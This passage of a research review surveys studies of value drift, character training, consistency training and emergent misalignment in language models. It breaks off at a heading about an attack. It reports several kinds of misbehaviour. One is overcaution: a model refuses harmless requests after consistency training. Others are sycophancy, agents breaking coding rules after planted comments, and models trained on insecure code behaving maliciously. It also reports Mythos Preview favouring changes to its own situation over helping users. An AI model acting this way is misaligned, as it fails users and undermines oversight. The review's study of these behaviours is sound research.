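Coding kept models in character in those experiments, but Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, found that models' manner changed after long coding sessions. They collected 57 real sessions, mostly software work, from volunteers. At various points they copied a session, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as what its favourite programming language was, and then discarded the copy so that the question could not affect the rest of the session. For comparison, they asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like a standard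 assistant. A model might say that it had no preferences after filler, but choose Python and explain why after a coding session.

In one session, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than they did after filler. All of them were continuing a transcript written by Claude, so the models from other companies may have been copying Claude's manner. When the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions, the average drop was only 0.165 points according to the main judge. When five judges were compared, they disagreed even on the direction of the change, though they agreed better about which models drifted more.

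The change was already present a tenth of the way through the sessions and then shrank slightly, so it was not a gradual loss of character. Sessions unrelated to the original had about the same effect. The type of question may also explain why the two studies differ. Ding and colleagues asked personal questions, similar to those that moved models away from the Assistant in the work of Lu and colleagues.

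In September 2026, Ding and colleagues extended the test to newer frontier models. Opus 5's score fell by 1.20 points, GPT-6's hardly changed, and Fable 5.1 was in between. This is direct evidence about frontier models, but only about their tone and willingness to express a preference. A model that says it has no favourite language might still pick Python every time in a forced choice. A short reminder restored the usual manner in nearly every model, but the reminder said they had no aesthetic preferences, which is almost the answer the judge was checking for.

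### When models talk to each other

Without a human to bring the conversation back to a task, models may settle into recurring patterns. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) describes a case that Anthropic reported in 2025. When two copies of Claude Opus 4 talked freely, over 90 per cent of conversations moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to symbolic exchanges with very few words. Researchers call this the "spiritual bliss" attractor, where "attractor" means a state that a system tends to reach from many starting points.

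Ko and Geiping looked for less dramatic attractors in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. Some debates paired a model with a copy of itself, and others paired two different models. The researchers converted each reply into 384 numbers representing its content and style, then subtracted the average for the topic. When models debated themselves, the replies of different models started close together in this 384-dimensional space, but by the end each model's replies were in a separate region.

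The researchers' main score for how separate these regions are is weaker evidence than it seems. It divides the average squared distance between two models' final replies by the spread of one model's replies, and the researchers treat any value above 1 as a sign of separation. But the distance includes both models' spreads, so the score can never be below 1, and two models with identical habits would score 2. The better evidence is that models returned to similar regions when the researchers repeated the debates or removed the assigned sides.

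Different models tended to become more alike when they talked. Ko and Geiping measured this as

1 − (distance between final replies when paired) / (distance when each debates itself).

The average over 17 pairings was 23.6 per cent. It was 68.0 per cent for the pairing of GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 nano, but −1.3 per cent for Grok 4.1 with Gemini Flash, which ended slightly further apart. The two models often influenced each other unequally. On average, GPT-4.1 nano moved 66.5 per cent of the way towards its partner's usual endpoint, and Claude Haiku only 26.6 per cent. Part of this difference may be noise, because a model whose final replies vary a lot will seem easier to influence. But partners also took up Haiku's habit of commenting on the conversation itself, which noise would not explain.

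These results mainly concern style. Ko and Geiping measured opinions separately by having each model fill in a questionnaire about the topic after every turn. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral positions, while Grok stayed strongly supportive. When Grok argued opposite sides of a topic, the replies became similar in style and content, but the stated opinions still differed. A researcher who looked only at the text could have mistaken this similarity for agreement.

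### Beliefs before and after

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured opinions and choices more directly. They asked a model a question, gave it something to do, then asked again. In one set of tests, it discussed moral dilemmas and safety questions with another model for up to ten rounds. In another, it read long political texts or did its own research before answering 51 political questions. The researchers also gave models tasks in which choosing a tool or action implied an opinion, as booking a vegan restaurant might imply support for veganism. The table gives the percentage of answers or actions that changed:

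| Model | Measure | Debate | Persuasion with facts | Reading | Research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Stated opinion | 54.7 | 72.7 | 13.5 | 1.7 |
| | Action | 40.6 | 43.3 | 10.1 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Stated opinion | 24.9 | 27.2 | 18.4 | 10.6 |
| | Action | 40.0 | 37.8 | 17.8 | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | Stated opinion | 44.4 | 37.8 | 12.2 | 10.1 |
| | Action | 23.9 | 25.0 | 9.1 | 8.1 |

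GPT-5 changed its stated opinion almost as often when its partner cited the views of high-status people (64.4 per cent) as when its partner gave it facts. A model can reasonably change its mind after hearing good arguments, but one that weighed evidence carefully should respond to the two quite differently, at least on moral questions. GPT-5's changes therefore look more like giving way to pressure than learning.

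The smaller changes after reading are harder to interpret. GPT-5 changed 13.5 per cent of its answers, but its overall position moved only about 7 percentage points towards conservatism after conservative texts and about 1 point towards progressivism after progressive ones. Many of the changes must have cancelled each other out, as random changes would.

Some studies find little drift. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) followed simulated characters with assigned values through repeated conversations. By the stricter measure, values drifted in only 1.9 per cent of GPT-4o's characters and 6.4 per cent of Gemma 4 E4B's. The method compares a character's first two conversations with its whole history, which includes those two, so it probably understates the drift.

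Alex Imas, Andy Hall and Jeremy Nguyen tested whether bad working conditions change agents' political attitudes. They ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro (Fortune, *AI turns Marxist rebel from overwork*). They found no big differences in attitudes based on how the agents were treated or paid (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Can you turn your AIs into Marxists?*, 2026). But when the agents wrote tweets and opinion pieces, the words "unionize" and "hierarchy" were especially typical of those given the more gruelling work.

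### Goals over long tasks

An agent can also drift away from an assigned goal. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, told models to maximise profits in a stock-trading simulation while messages urged them to favour companies with low emissions. All the newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, kept to the goal for 30 steps, but the older GPT-4o-mini did not. When newer models took over after GPT-4o-mini had drifted, many continued its mistakes, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered. The simulation measures how well a model pursues an assigned goal, and a model can fail at that without preferring another goal. In a related test, some models bought the right new stocks but failed to sell the wrong ones they already held.

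Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, used drift from instructions to look for a model's own values. They gave coding agents a rule that favoured one value over another, then planted comments in the code that argued for breaking it. When the rule favoured speed and the comments argued for security, GPT-5 mini broke the rule more and more often, and by the ninth of 12 tasks it did so in every run. It did not drift in this way when the two values were swapped. Drift may therefore reveal a stable preference. Not every model fit this pattern, since Grok Code Fast 1 drifted away from privacy. Some comments also looked like warnings from auditors or lawyers, which a sensible engineer might obey.

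### Adaptation or a change of preference?

Some of these changes may be ordinary adaptation to a conversation partner rather than instability. *The Narrative Continuity Test* (Natangelo, 2025) accepts such adaptation as normal if something in the context justifies it and the speaker makes the change explicit. The second condition seems too strict for tone, since people rarely announce a change of tone, but it is more reasonable for opinions. If a model says that vaccines do not cause autism, and three turns later tells an insistent user that they might, it should at least be able to explain why its answer changed.

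One sign that a model is adapting to the conversation is that the change reverses when the conversation returns to ordinary topics. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play a broker who helped with insider trading, it moved far from the Assistant persona. It returned to its normal range after several requests for ordinary explanations. Qwen had complied with earlier harmful requests, but it now refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the reruns, which suggests a partial recovery.

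Another test is whether a model changes when nobody is pushing it. *Model vs. User* (Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues, 2026) tracked pairs of opposing values, such as independence and security, in three open-weight models over ten turns, using a probe that estimated from the activations which values were present. When a simulated user argued for one value, the models usually moved towards it. But when the user and the model's instructions favoured opposing values, the side that matched the model's original leaning usually had more influence. Qwen3 14B also moved towards security when neither it nor the user had been told to favour a value. However, the probe read the activations after the whole conversation, so it may have picked up the user's values as well as the model's.

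A more decisive experiment would give a model the same forced choices before and after a long conversation, using outcomes unrelated to the conversation's topic. It would repeat the choices after filler text and again after a new user had changed the subject. If the model had only adapted to the first user, its tone would change but its ranking of the outcomes would stay the same. If its preferences had drifted, its choices between these unrelated outcomes would change too, and some of those changes would remain with the new user. None of these studies ran that experiment.

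## What character training does to stability and coherence

Character training is a stage of post-training in which a developer tries to give the assistant lasting traits and values. It alters the model's parameters, so its effects should appear in every later conversation. A long conversation leaves the parameters unchanged, and the next user starts again with the default persona.

As Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues explain in *Open Character Training* (2025), Anthropic wants Claude to have traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness, and trains it using a constitution, a written list of principles. OpenAI trains its models to follow its Model Spec, a document listing the behaviour it wants. The hope is that an assistant with a settled character will respond well to new and difficult situations and to users whose values differ. Neither company has published its full method,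 so Maiya and colleagues built an open version.

### From ten statements to a character

The researchers wrote constitutions for 11 characters, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately malicious ones. Each constitution has about ten first-person statements. The humorous one includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". Anthropic's 2023 constitution, by contrast, gave a model instructions for picking the better of two responses.

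The researchers gave a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, a constitution and had it answer a set of prompts in character. The model in training answered the same prompts without the constitution. The researchers then adjusted the parameters of the model in training to make the in-character replies more likely and its own replies less likely.

Next, the researchers had the adjusted model produce its own training data. It wrote 10,000 reflections on itself, such as a Wikipedia-style biography, and held 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself. They then trained it on these texts to teach it details of the character that the constitution left out. A Llama model trained to be nonchalant, for instance, wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". They repeated the process with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

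### A choice between 150 traits

To measure the effect, Maiya and colleagues gave a model two traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing its choice. The model then answered an ordinary user's request, and GLM 4.5 Air judged which trait the reply showed. From 25,000 judged replies, they gave each of about 150 traits an Elo score, the rating used for chess players. A trait with a 200-point lead over another should win about 76 per cent of their matchups, and one with a 400-point lead about 91 per cent.

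Before training, the three models' rankings of the traits had an average correlation of 0.44. After training with the loving constitution, it rose to 0.87. The scores also spread out, which means the models chose their favourite traits more reliably. Scores for traits such as arrogance fell, although the constitution described only the traits the researchers wanted.

The higher correlation shows that training can give different models similar characters, but not that any one model's preferences became more coherent. All three models learned the same constitution from the same teacher, so we would expect them to converge. Part of the rise may also be statistical. When most scores are close to 1,000, as they were before training, small errors can reorder the traits and lower the correlation between models.

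The wider spread of scores is better evidence of coherence. If a model's preferences were circular, each trait would win some comparisons and lose others, and the scores would stay close together. But these preferences are mostly about style. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the sarcastic, casual, protective and poetic versions of Llama all avoided helping, each in its own way.

Character training can change more than a model's manner, though. Llama's score on the MMLU exam fell from 67.4 to 53.9 per cent after training on the malicious constitution, which included instructions to give subtly misleading advice. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a constitution that included preferences for particular cheeses and American companies. After training on it, the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b almost always chose them, which it had rarely done before.

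### Staying in character

Maiya and colleagues also tried to make the models break character. They added instructions to 500 prompts, such as telling the model to ignore any role-play and answer naturally, and trained a small classifier to recognise which of the 11 characters had written a reply. Models given a character only through a prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. The trained models kept their characters best on average. Activation steering, which pushes a model's activations towards a trait while it writes, worked well for Llama and Gemma but poorly for Qwen.

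In a harder test, the original model wrote the first reply, the user said "Tell me more", and a trained model continued. The earlier reply encouraged the trained model to carry on in the plain voice of the original. The table gives the classifier's F1 score, which would be 1 if it identified every character correctly:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's replies only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
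| Teacher's replies, then reflections and conversations | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

Llama's rise from 0.79 to 0.95 measures what the reflections and conversations added, not the effect of character training as a whole, because both rows describe models that had already learned a character. It is still evidence of stability, since the fully trained models returned to their character when the conversation pulled them away from it. However, the test covers only one further reply, and a classifier can identify a poetic character by its metaphors without measuring its values.

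The researchers report gains in coherence too, but they mean response coherence, or how well the parts of a text fit together and suit its prompt. A model can write more coherent replies without having transitive preferences. A judge model chose the trained Llama's replies over those of a prompted Llama in 89.2 per cent of comparisons, and over those of a steered Llama in 78.4 per cent. One steered reply about vaccines had turned into a rant of capital letters and long strings of hyphenated words. The judge was again GLM 4.5 Air, which had also been the teacher model in the character training and may have favoured replies like its own. Another limitation is that all three trained models had fewer than 10 billion parameters.

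### Utilities before and after

Other researchers later measured the same models' preferences in *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from Arcadia Alignment (June 2026). They used the method of Mazeika and colleagues to compare these models, and models with other kinds of extra training, with the models they were trained from. Almost all the trained models were less decisive than the originals, on a scale from 0 to 1 that the note treats as a measure of coherent preferences. So character training made the models more opinionated about their own traits but apparently weakened their preferences about other things.

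A model can become less decisive without contradicting itself more often. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026), which uses the same list of 500 items, fits a Thurstonian model in which every item has a variance of 1. If three items have utilities of 4, 2 and 0, the language model should choose each one over the next about 92 per cent of the time. With utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, the figure is only 64 per cent, although the order is the same and there is still no cycle. But contradictions would also lower decisiveness. If a language model always chose A over B, B over C and C over A, the best fit would give all three the same utility, even though its answers never varied.

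To tell these explanations apart, we need a test of transitivity before and after training. Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, ran one. They trained four models to be cautious about money and other resources, using constitutions with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid". A copy of each model with the constitution in its prompt acted as the teacher. The table compares the original models with the 12 versions of each that learned a risk-averse constitution:

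| Model | Decisiveness before | Decisiveness after | Transitivity before | Transitivity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.590 | 0.439–0.497 | 0.946 | 0.930–0.952 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.687 | 0.599–0.614 | 0.964 | 0.950–0.961 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.849 | 0.748–0.809 | 0.937 | 0.892–0.936 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.881 | 0.886–0.896 | 0.949 | 0.950–0.959 |

Transitivity, measured here as the share of pairwise preferences that agree with the fitted ranking, giving firmer preferences more weight, changed little in the Qwen models. Dhoot and colleagues therefore conclude that these models' preferences became weaker but not less coherent. Training the models to seek risk or be neutral towards it reduced decisiveness even more than training them to be cautious, which suggests that the training process caused the drop, not the cautious character. Gemma 4 12B is a partial exception, because all 12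 of its versions became less transitive. In the worst one, the share of preferences that contradicted the ranking rose from 6.3 to 10.8 per cent.

Some of the lost decisiveness may come from position bias, which makes preferences look weaker when researchers vary the order of the options. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) reports that GLM-4.5-Air became less decisive and less consistent across option orders after extra training on documents about desired behaviour.

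### The same caution in a different task

Dhoot and colleagues aimed for a particular degree of caution, described by the utility function

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x),

where x is a gain in dollars. An even chance of $100 or nothing has an average utility of 0.5 × (−0.368) + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.684, the same as receiving $38 for certain. An agent with this function should therefore accept a sure $40 instead of the gamble. But it should turn down a sure $5 for a 75 per cent chance of $600.

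The training used open-ended situations, with no menus of numerical gambles. The researchers then tested whether the caution carried over to different kinds of task. These are the percentages of intended choices for two of the models, before training and after training with the best of the 12 constitutions:

| Task | Qwen3.8 27B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Decision inside a larger piece of work | 26 → 97 | 70 → 100 |
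| Choice made through a software tool | 57 → 100 | 36 → 100 |
| Probabilities described in words | 19 → 97 | 97 → 100 |
| Free division of a budget | 11 → 86 | 8 → 0 |
| Gambles that are worth taking | 100 → 98 | 100 → 0 |

The trained Gemma model learned to avoid risk altogether, which is a stable preference but not the one the constitution described. The last two rows show that it refused every favourable gamble and put none of the budget at risk. Its three perfect scores alone would also fit a model with the right amount of caution.

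Qwen learned the right degree of caution in these tasks but was much less consistent elsewhere. On ordinary menus of numerical gambles, most of its trained versions made the intended choice only 29 to 37 per cent of the time, while the original model with the constitution in its prompt did so 85 to 89 per cent of the time. The menus contained different gambles, so the results aren't directly comparable, but the large gap suggests that the new character appears mainly in tasks like those used in training.

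This is the closest test so far of how character training affects coherence and stability together, but the changed tasks all concern risk. Dhoot and colleagues did not test whether the models' wider utilities stay the same when the task changes, as *LLMs Contain Multitudes* did for models without this training. They also did not use the ladders of better and worse outcomes that Ajayi and colleagues designed.

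### Training a model to agree with itself

Character training might make a model's preferences more stable as a side effect, while consistency training aims at stability directly. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) start with a prompt the model answers well and add something that should make no difference, such as a user's remark in favour of the wrong answer to a sum. They then train the model to give the altered prompt the same reply it gave the original.

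Another version of the method trains the model's activations, instead of its words, to be similar on the original and altered prompts, but only over the text that both prompts end with. Both versions reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, by about the same amount.

Training on the words worked better against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. In one test of Gemini 2.5 Flash, it cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 67.8 to 2.9 per cent. But the model also refused more of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous, so it became more consistent partly by wrongly treating harmless requests like harmful ones.

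People still decide which differences matter when they choose the original prompts and the additions. The method also assumes the model's original answer is good. Irpan and colleagues removed prompts that had produced unsafe answers, because training on those answers might have made the model consistently unsafe.

Africa and Mani (2026) demonstrate this risk in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*. They tried seven consistency training methods on 108 models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. To produce sycophancy, they trained models on conversations in which users gave correct answers to arithmetic problems and the model confirmed them. The models then confirmed wrong answers too. Consistency training usually made the sycophancy worse, and reduced it in only 12 to 42 per cent of runs, depending on the method.

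Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself can amplify a fault. Suppose we ask a model the same question three times and train it on the answer it gives at least twice. If it flatters the user 60 per cent of the time, the majority answer will be flattering about 65 per cent of the time; if it flatters 30 per cent of the time, that falls to about 22 per cent. The methods in the study are more complicated than a vote, but they can have the same effect, since rewarding agreement tends to reinforce whatever the model already does most.

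### One bad habit and many bad traits

Training can also change a character by accident. In 2025, Jan Betley and other researchers trained a model to answer coding requests with insecure code and not mention the flaws. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned when its goals or conduct conflict with what people want from it.

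*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that most of the wider bad behaviour disappeared when researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course. The model had evidently learned more than how to write bad code. The training seems to have taught it what sort of assistant it was, helpful if it wrote flawed code for a teacher and malicious if it slipped that code to an unsuspecting customer.

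Persona vectors offer a way to describe that change inside the network. Each is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a trait, much as the Assistant Axis of Lu and colleagues corresponds to the default persona. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed the idea in 2025 and found the vectors by prompting models with descriptions of traits. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarises their finding that models that moved further along a vector during training expressed the trait more strongly. Even training on mathematics problems with invalid solutions made models more inclined towards evil. Developers could also use the vectors to flag suspicious data before training on it.

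### Do linked traits make a unified character?

These results suggest that a model's traits are connected. If they were independent, training on insecure code would change only the model's code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* gives the most direct evidence. Four unrelated kinds of harmful training data acted through the same small group of directions in the model's activations, and these directions existed before the harmful training. When the researchers removed them throughout training, the rate of broad misalignment fell from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to the original model produced misalignment in up to 45.4 per cent of replies.

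*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found that harmful training strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm and weakened those related to the assistant's identity. Changing a single feature could make an aligned model misbehave in up to 62 per cent of cases, or bring a misaligned one almost back to normal. Human-written documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but question-and-answer examples made from them did. Perhaps the Assistant changes when the model learns to write a villain's answers in the Assistant's place, but not when it only reads about a villain.

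Desirable traits seem to be connected too. Dhoot and colleagues found that identity statements such as "I am risk-averse" worked better in all four models than instructions about what to do in a given situation. The cautious characters also came to favor immediate rewards more, although nobody had asked for that. This fits Marks and colleagues' view that training provides evidence about who the Assistant is and the network fills in the rest of the character.

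But connected traits don't guarantee that a model's character stays consistent from one answer to the next. Suppose a trained model gives harmful answers 28 per cent of the time. It might always answer the same 28 per cent of questions harmfully, or it might answer every question harmfully 28 per cent of the time. The first pattern could come from a consistent bad character with particular aims, while the second means that the same question brings out different characters.

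Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, looked for this difference by asking each model the same 175 questions 20 times. They chose questions that were clear and either important or easy to judge, such as whether it is fine to drive home after four beers. Another model grouped the 20 answers so that answers in different groups contradicted each other. If a fraction pₖ of the answers falls in group k, the number of positions the model effectively holds is

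e^H, where H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ.

A model that always takes one position scores 1, and a model that splits its answers equally between two positions scores 2. Sixteen standard models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from GPT-4o mini to Fable 5, averaged about 1.06. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code averaged about 2.4. It gave five incompatible identities when asked 20 times to describe itself.

Another version of GPT-4.1 had learned harmless-looking facts that together matched Adolf Hitler's biography. Graham and colleagues found that it was as likely to answer "Hitler" when the user asked "Who am I?" as when the user asked who the model was. Earlier researchers had concluded that such a model adopts a Hitler persona, but this result looks more like a strong association with the name than a character with a point of view.

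The comparison is somewhat unfair to the altered models, because developers train standard models to answer many of these questions in a particular way. Training on insecure code also reduced GPT-4.1's accuracy on school mathematics from 94 to 78 per cent, so some contradictions may come from a general loss of ability. But the Hitler model still contradicted itself more than standard models did, even though its mathematics score did not fall.

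Africa and Mani's results also suggest that emergent misalignment is fragile. Two of their consistency training methods reduced it in about three-quarters of runs but tended to strengthen sycophancy. Africa and Mani propose that consistency training suppresses brittle behaviour and strengthens stable behaviour. Their follow-up tests weaken this explanation, because training the models on their own answers, without selecting the more consistent ones, produced much of the improvement.

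A model's traits may be linked to each other more consistently than the model keeps to any one character. Stories rarely feature a saboteur who is otherwise honest and kind, so a network trained on human writing could learn to associate sabotage with dishonesty and unkindness, and produce them together. That would explain why one bad habit leads to others, and why a model can still answer as a saboteur in one reply and a normal assistant in the next. On this view, each character the network can write is coherent, and narrow training changes how often each one appears.

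Further training doesn't always determine which character will answer. *Knowingly Wrong* describes a 2026 study by Dubiński and colleagues in which adding harmless data, or training on it afterwards, hid emergent misalignment from general tests. The bad behaviour returned when prompts resembled the harmful training data. Graham and colleagues found that mixing harmless data into politically slanted economics training brought contradictions back to normal. But in their main test they used only one wording of each question, so they would have missed a character that appears only in particular contexts.

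## Values observed in deployed models

Researchers wrote nearly all the prompts in the studies described so far. Most people who use an assistant want help with something and are not testing its values, so it could behave quite differently with them. Evidence of how it behaves with ordinary users comes mainly from developers, because they have the conversation records and early access to the models.

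### A week of conversations with Claude

For *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues randomly sampled 700,000 conversations that people had with Claude during one week in February 2025, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They kept the 308,210 in which Claude's reply depended more on interpretation than on facts. To protect users' privacy, they had Claude models read the conversations and label the values in Claude's replies. For example, if a user complained about a role at work that didn't suit them and Claude suggested reshaping it, the label might be "personal agency". The researchers counted users' values only when users stated them outright.

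The analysis produced 3,307 different value labels for Claude, with an average of about four per conversation. The most common were "helpfulness" (in 23.4 per cent of conversations), "professionalism" (22.9), "transparency" (17.4), "clarity" (16.6) and "thoroughness" (14.3). Together these five made up almost a quarter of all labels applied.

These are the values of a good employee, and they reveal little about which outcomes Claude would prefer. Users rarely ask an assistant to weigh lives in one country against lives in another, so the conversations cannot confirm or refute the exchange rates reported by Mazeika and colleagues. The conversations do show the kind of value judgment an assistant routinely makes, which the forced choices leave out almost entirely.

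Human reviewers agreed with the labels 98.8 per cent of the time, so the labels describe the replies well, but this doesn't show that the values guided the replies. A thorough reply gets the label "thoroughness" whether the model weighed thoroughness against brevity or simply writes long answers. The labels also don't record which values the model gave up in favour of others. If Claude helps someone write a frank letter, the label "honesty" doesn't show how much unkindness Claude would have accepted to be honest.

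### Which values depended on the task

Huang and colleagues found that the most common values were also the most constant across tasks. They measured this by dividing the standard deviation of a value's frequency across tasks by its average frequency. "Transparency" had the lowest ratio, at 1.23, followed by "helpfulness" at 1.30. In both cases the standard deviation was larger than the average, so even these values were constant only in comparison with the rest. Rare values would have high ratios by chance alone, because a small number of cases can't spread evenly over many tasks. Three-quarters of the labels appeared in fewer than 0.04 per cent of conversations, or about 120 in the sample.

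Other values were closely tied to particular tasks. "Healthy boundaries" came up in relationship advice, "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events, and "human agency" in conversations about the ethics of technology. The researchers measured each link with the formula

r = (O − E) / √(E(1 − p)(1 − q)),

where O is how often the value occurred in the task, E is how often it would occur if the two were unrelated, and p and q are the shares of all labels that belong to the value and to the task. Suppose there are 300,000 labels, of which 600 are "healthy boundaries" and 3,000 come from relationship advice. We would expect 6 to be both. If 60 are, r is about 22, far above the study's threshold of 4.33 for significance.

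With ten times as much data in the same proportions, r would rise to about 70, although the link would be no stronger. A high r therefore shows that a link is real, but it does not justify the researchers' claim that one link is stronger than another.

None of this is evidence of instability, since different tasks can properly call for different values. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* used controlled experiments to put the same question in two tasks, which rarely happens in real conversations.

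### Support, reframing and resistance

Claude also classified how each reply treated the user's values. In 35.7 per cent of conversations it found no user values to respond to. The last column leaves those conversations out:

| Response to the user's values | Share of all conversations | Share where user values were present |
|---|---|---|
| Strong support | 28.2% | 43.9% |
| Mild support | 14.5% | 22.6% |
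| Neutral acknowledgment | 9.6% | 14.9% |
| Reframing | 6.6% | 10.3% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% | 4.7% |

Claude most often gave strong support when users valued things like community building. It most often resisted strongly when they expressed "rule-breaking" or "moral nihilism", usually while trying to get harmful or explicit content. Claude tended to state its own values openly when it resisted, but left them mostly implicit in friendly exchanges. The classification is fairly loose, though. A separate search found stated user values in only 45.1 per cent of conversations, so in at least 19 per cent Claude was responding to something not included in that figure.

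The model's values are hard to distinguish from the user's. When Claude supported a user who had stated a value, its response received the same value label as the user's message in 20.1 per cent of cases. Huang and colleagues leave open whether this is proper responsiveness or sycophancy. A model with no values of its own could produce similar results by adopting whatever the user cared about and refusing a list of forbidden requests.

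Reframing is harder to explain that way. In conversations about mental health and relationships, users often expressed values such as self-improvement or physical attractiveness, and Claude tended to respond with emotional validation. Users had not asked for this emphasis, and no rule obviously required it. Still, measuring how much of it is Claude's own would require replaying the same conversations with the user's values changed.

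Another weakness is that the study used Claude to judge Claude. The researchers acknowledge that a model trained to be helpful may identify helpfulness too often. They also all worked for Claude's developer. The study's great advantage is its scale. Among hundreds of thousands of real conversations, the researchers found rare labels such as "dominance" and "amorality", which pointed to users who had got around the model's safeguards. Few people designing a questionnaire would have thought to look for these values.

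### Choosing between 3,600 tasks

Developers also test preferences before or at release and publish the results in system cards, which are documents about a model's abilities and risks. The card for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), a model that Anthropic did not release to the public, describes one of the more detailed tests. Anthropic drew up 3,600 tasks, most based on real use, and repeatedly offered the model two at a time. The model was free to choose and had to do the task it picked. Anthropic used these choices to give each task an Elo score.

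Mythos Preview preferred difficult tasks more strongly than any earlier Claude model in the comparison. It was the only one with a significant preference for tasks that gave it more freedom. It ranked high-stakes ethical dilemmas and the invention of languages and worlds highest, and revenge, sabotage and propaganda lowest.

Anthropic then changed the prompt. One version was more casual and did not require the model to do the task, one said that other agents would complete any remaining tasks, and others asked which task seemed most enjoyable, engaging or helpful. Excluding the "helpful" version, the rankings correlated at 0.73 to 0.89. This is reasonably stable, though lower than the 0.96 that *LLMs Contain Multitudes* found between writing tasks for a very different list of outcomes. Some of the gap may be noise, which could be checked by repeating the original prompt. But requests for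 help with harassment or hacking rank last under every wording, which raises the correlation.

The ranking by helpfulness correlated with the ranking by preference at only 0.48. Anthropic concludes that the model's preferences differ from its judgments of what is most helpful. For example, the model chose designing an artwork about an animal's senses over designing a cheap water filter, while acknowledging that the filter was more useful.

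Follow-up tests suggest that the preference for invented languages is part of a broader preference. The model liked inventing new kinds of music, mathematics or ecosystems just as much, but no longer favored the language task when it was reduced to a simple vocabulary list. The preference therefore extended sensibly to new cases, and Ajayi and colleagues consider this a better test of coherence than a good fit.

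Anthropic also used probes to look for emotion concepts in the activations just before the model began a task. In all four Claude models tested, preference for a task correlated with high arousal (0.35 to 0.43) but not consistently with pleasantness (−0.14 to 0.22). This is evidence against the suspicion that models simply rank tasks by how pleasant they sound.

### Who is asking

A second test in the card pitted the model's own interests against its trained values. Anthropic asked Mythos Preview to choose between a change it had suggested to improve its own situation and either helping a user or avoiding a harm. It chose the change 83 per cent of the time when the alternative was saving a user a few hours, but only 12 per cent of the time when the alternative was sparing someone a minor harm, such as an insult.

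Both figures come from a prompt that began by saying the question came from Anthropic's model welfare team, which hints at the answer the team hopes to hear. Anthropic also tried a neutral version, one about future Claude models, and one warning that training may lead models to undervalue their own welfare. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* cites a recent Anthropic system card as evidence that preferences shift substantially with who asks and how, but notes that the test covers one family of models and a narrow scenario. The 83 per cent is therefore best read as specific to the prompt that named the welfare team.

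The card reports more consistency in interviews. Claude Opus 4.6 interviewed Mythos Preview about 50 times on each of 17 topics, such as its lack of long-term memory. A judge model rated the consistency of Mythos Preview's final views above 8, the level labelled "highly consistent". Leading questions swayed Mythos Preview somewhat, but less than they swayed earlier models.

However, those final views were often very long and consisted mostly of doubts about whether the model has any moral standing. A judge could find fifty such statements consistent because they contain the same hedges. In three longer interviews, where the model had access to internal documents, its estimate of the chance that it is a moral patient (a being whose interests matter for their own sake) ranged from 5 to 40 per cent.

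Training could also produce consistent answers directly. Mythos Preview raised this worry itself in 83 per cent of the interviews, and Anthropic calls the reliability of such self-reports highly uncertain. The model endorsed the constitution used in its training in all 25 trials, but a comment elsewhere in the card explains the problem: "If any spec-trained model would endorse any spec, my endorsement is worthless." The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in *Opus 4.7 Part 3* that a later model answers welfare questions as if training had taught it how.

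Later assessments still depend on the information the model is given. Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Opus 5* that the model first estimated its chance of being a moral patient at 41 per cent. After it received a draft of its system card and other internal documents, its estimate was 15 to 35 per cent. Mowshowitz suspects that the choice of documents skewed the second estimate, though new information can also justify a change.

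### An attack that the model called harmful

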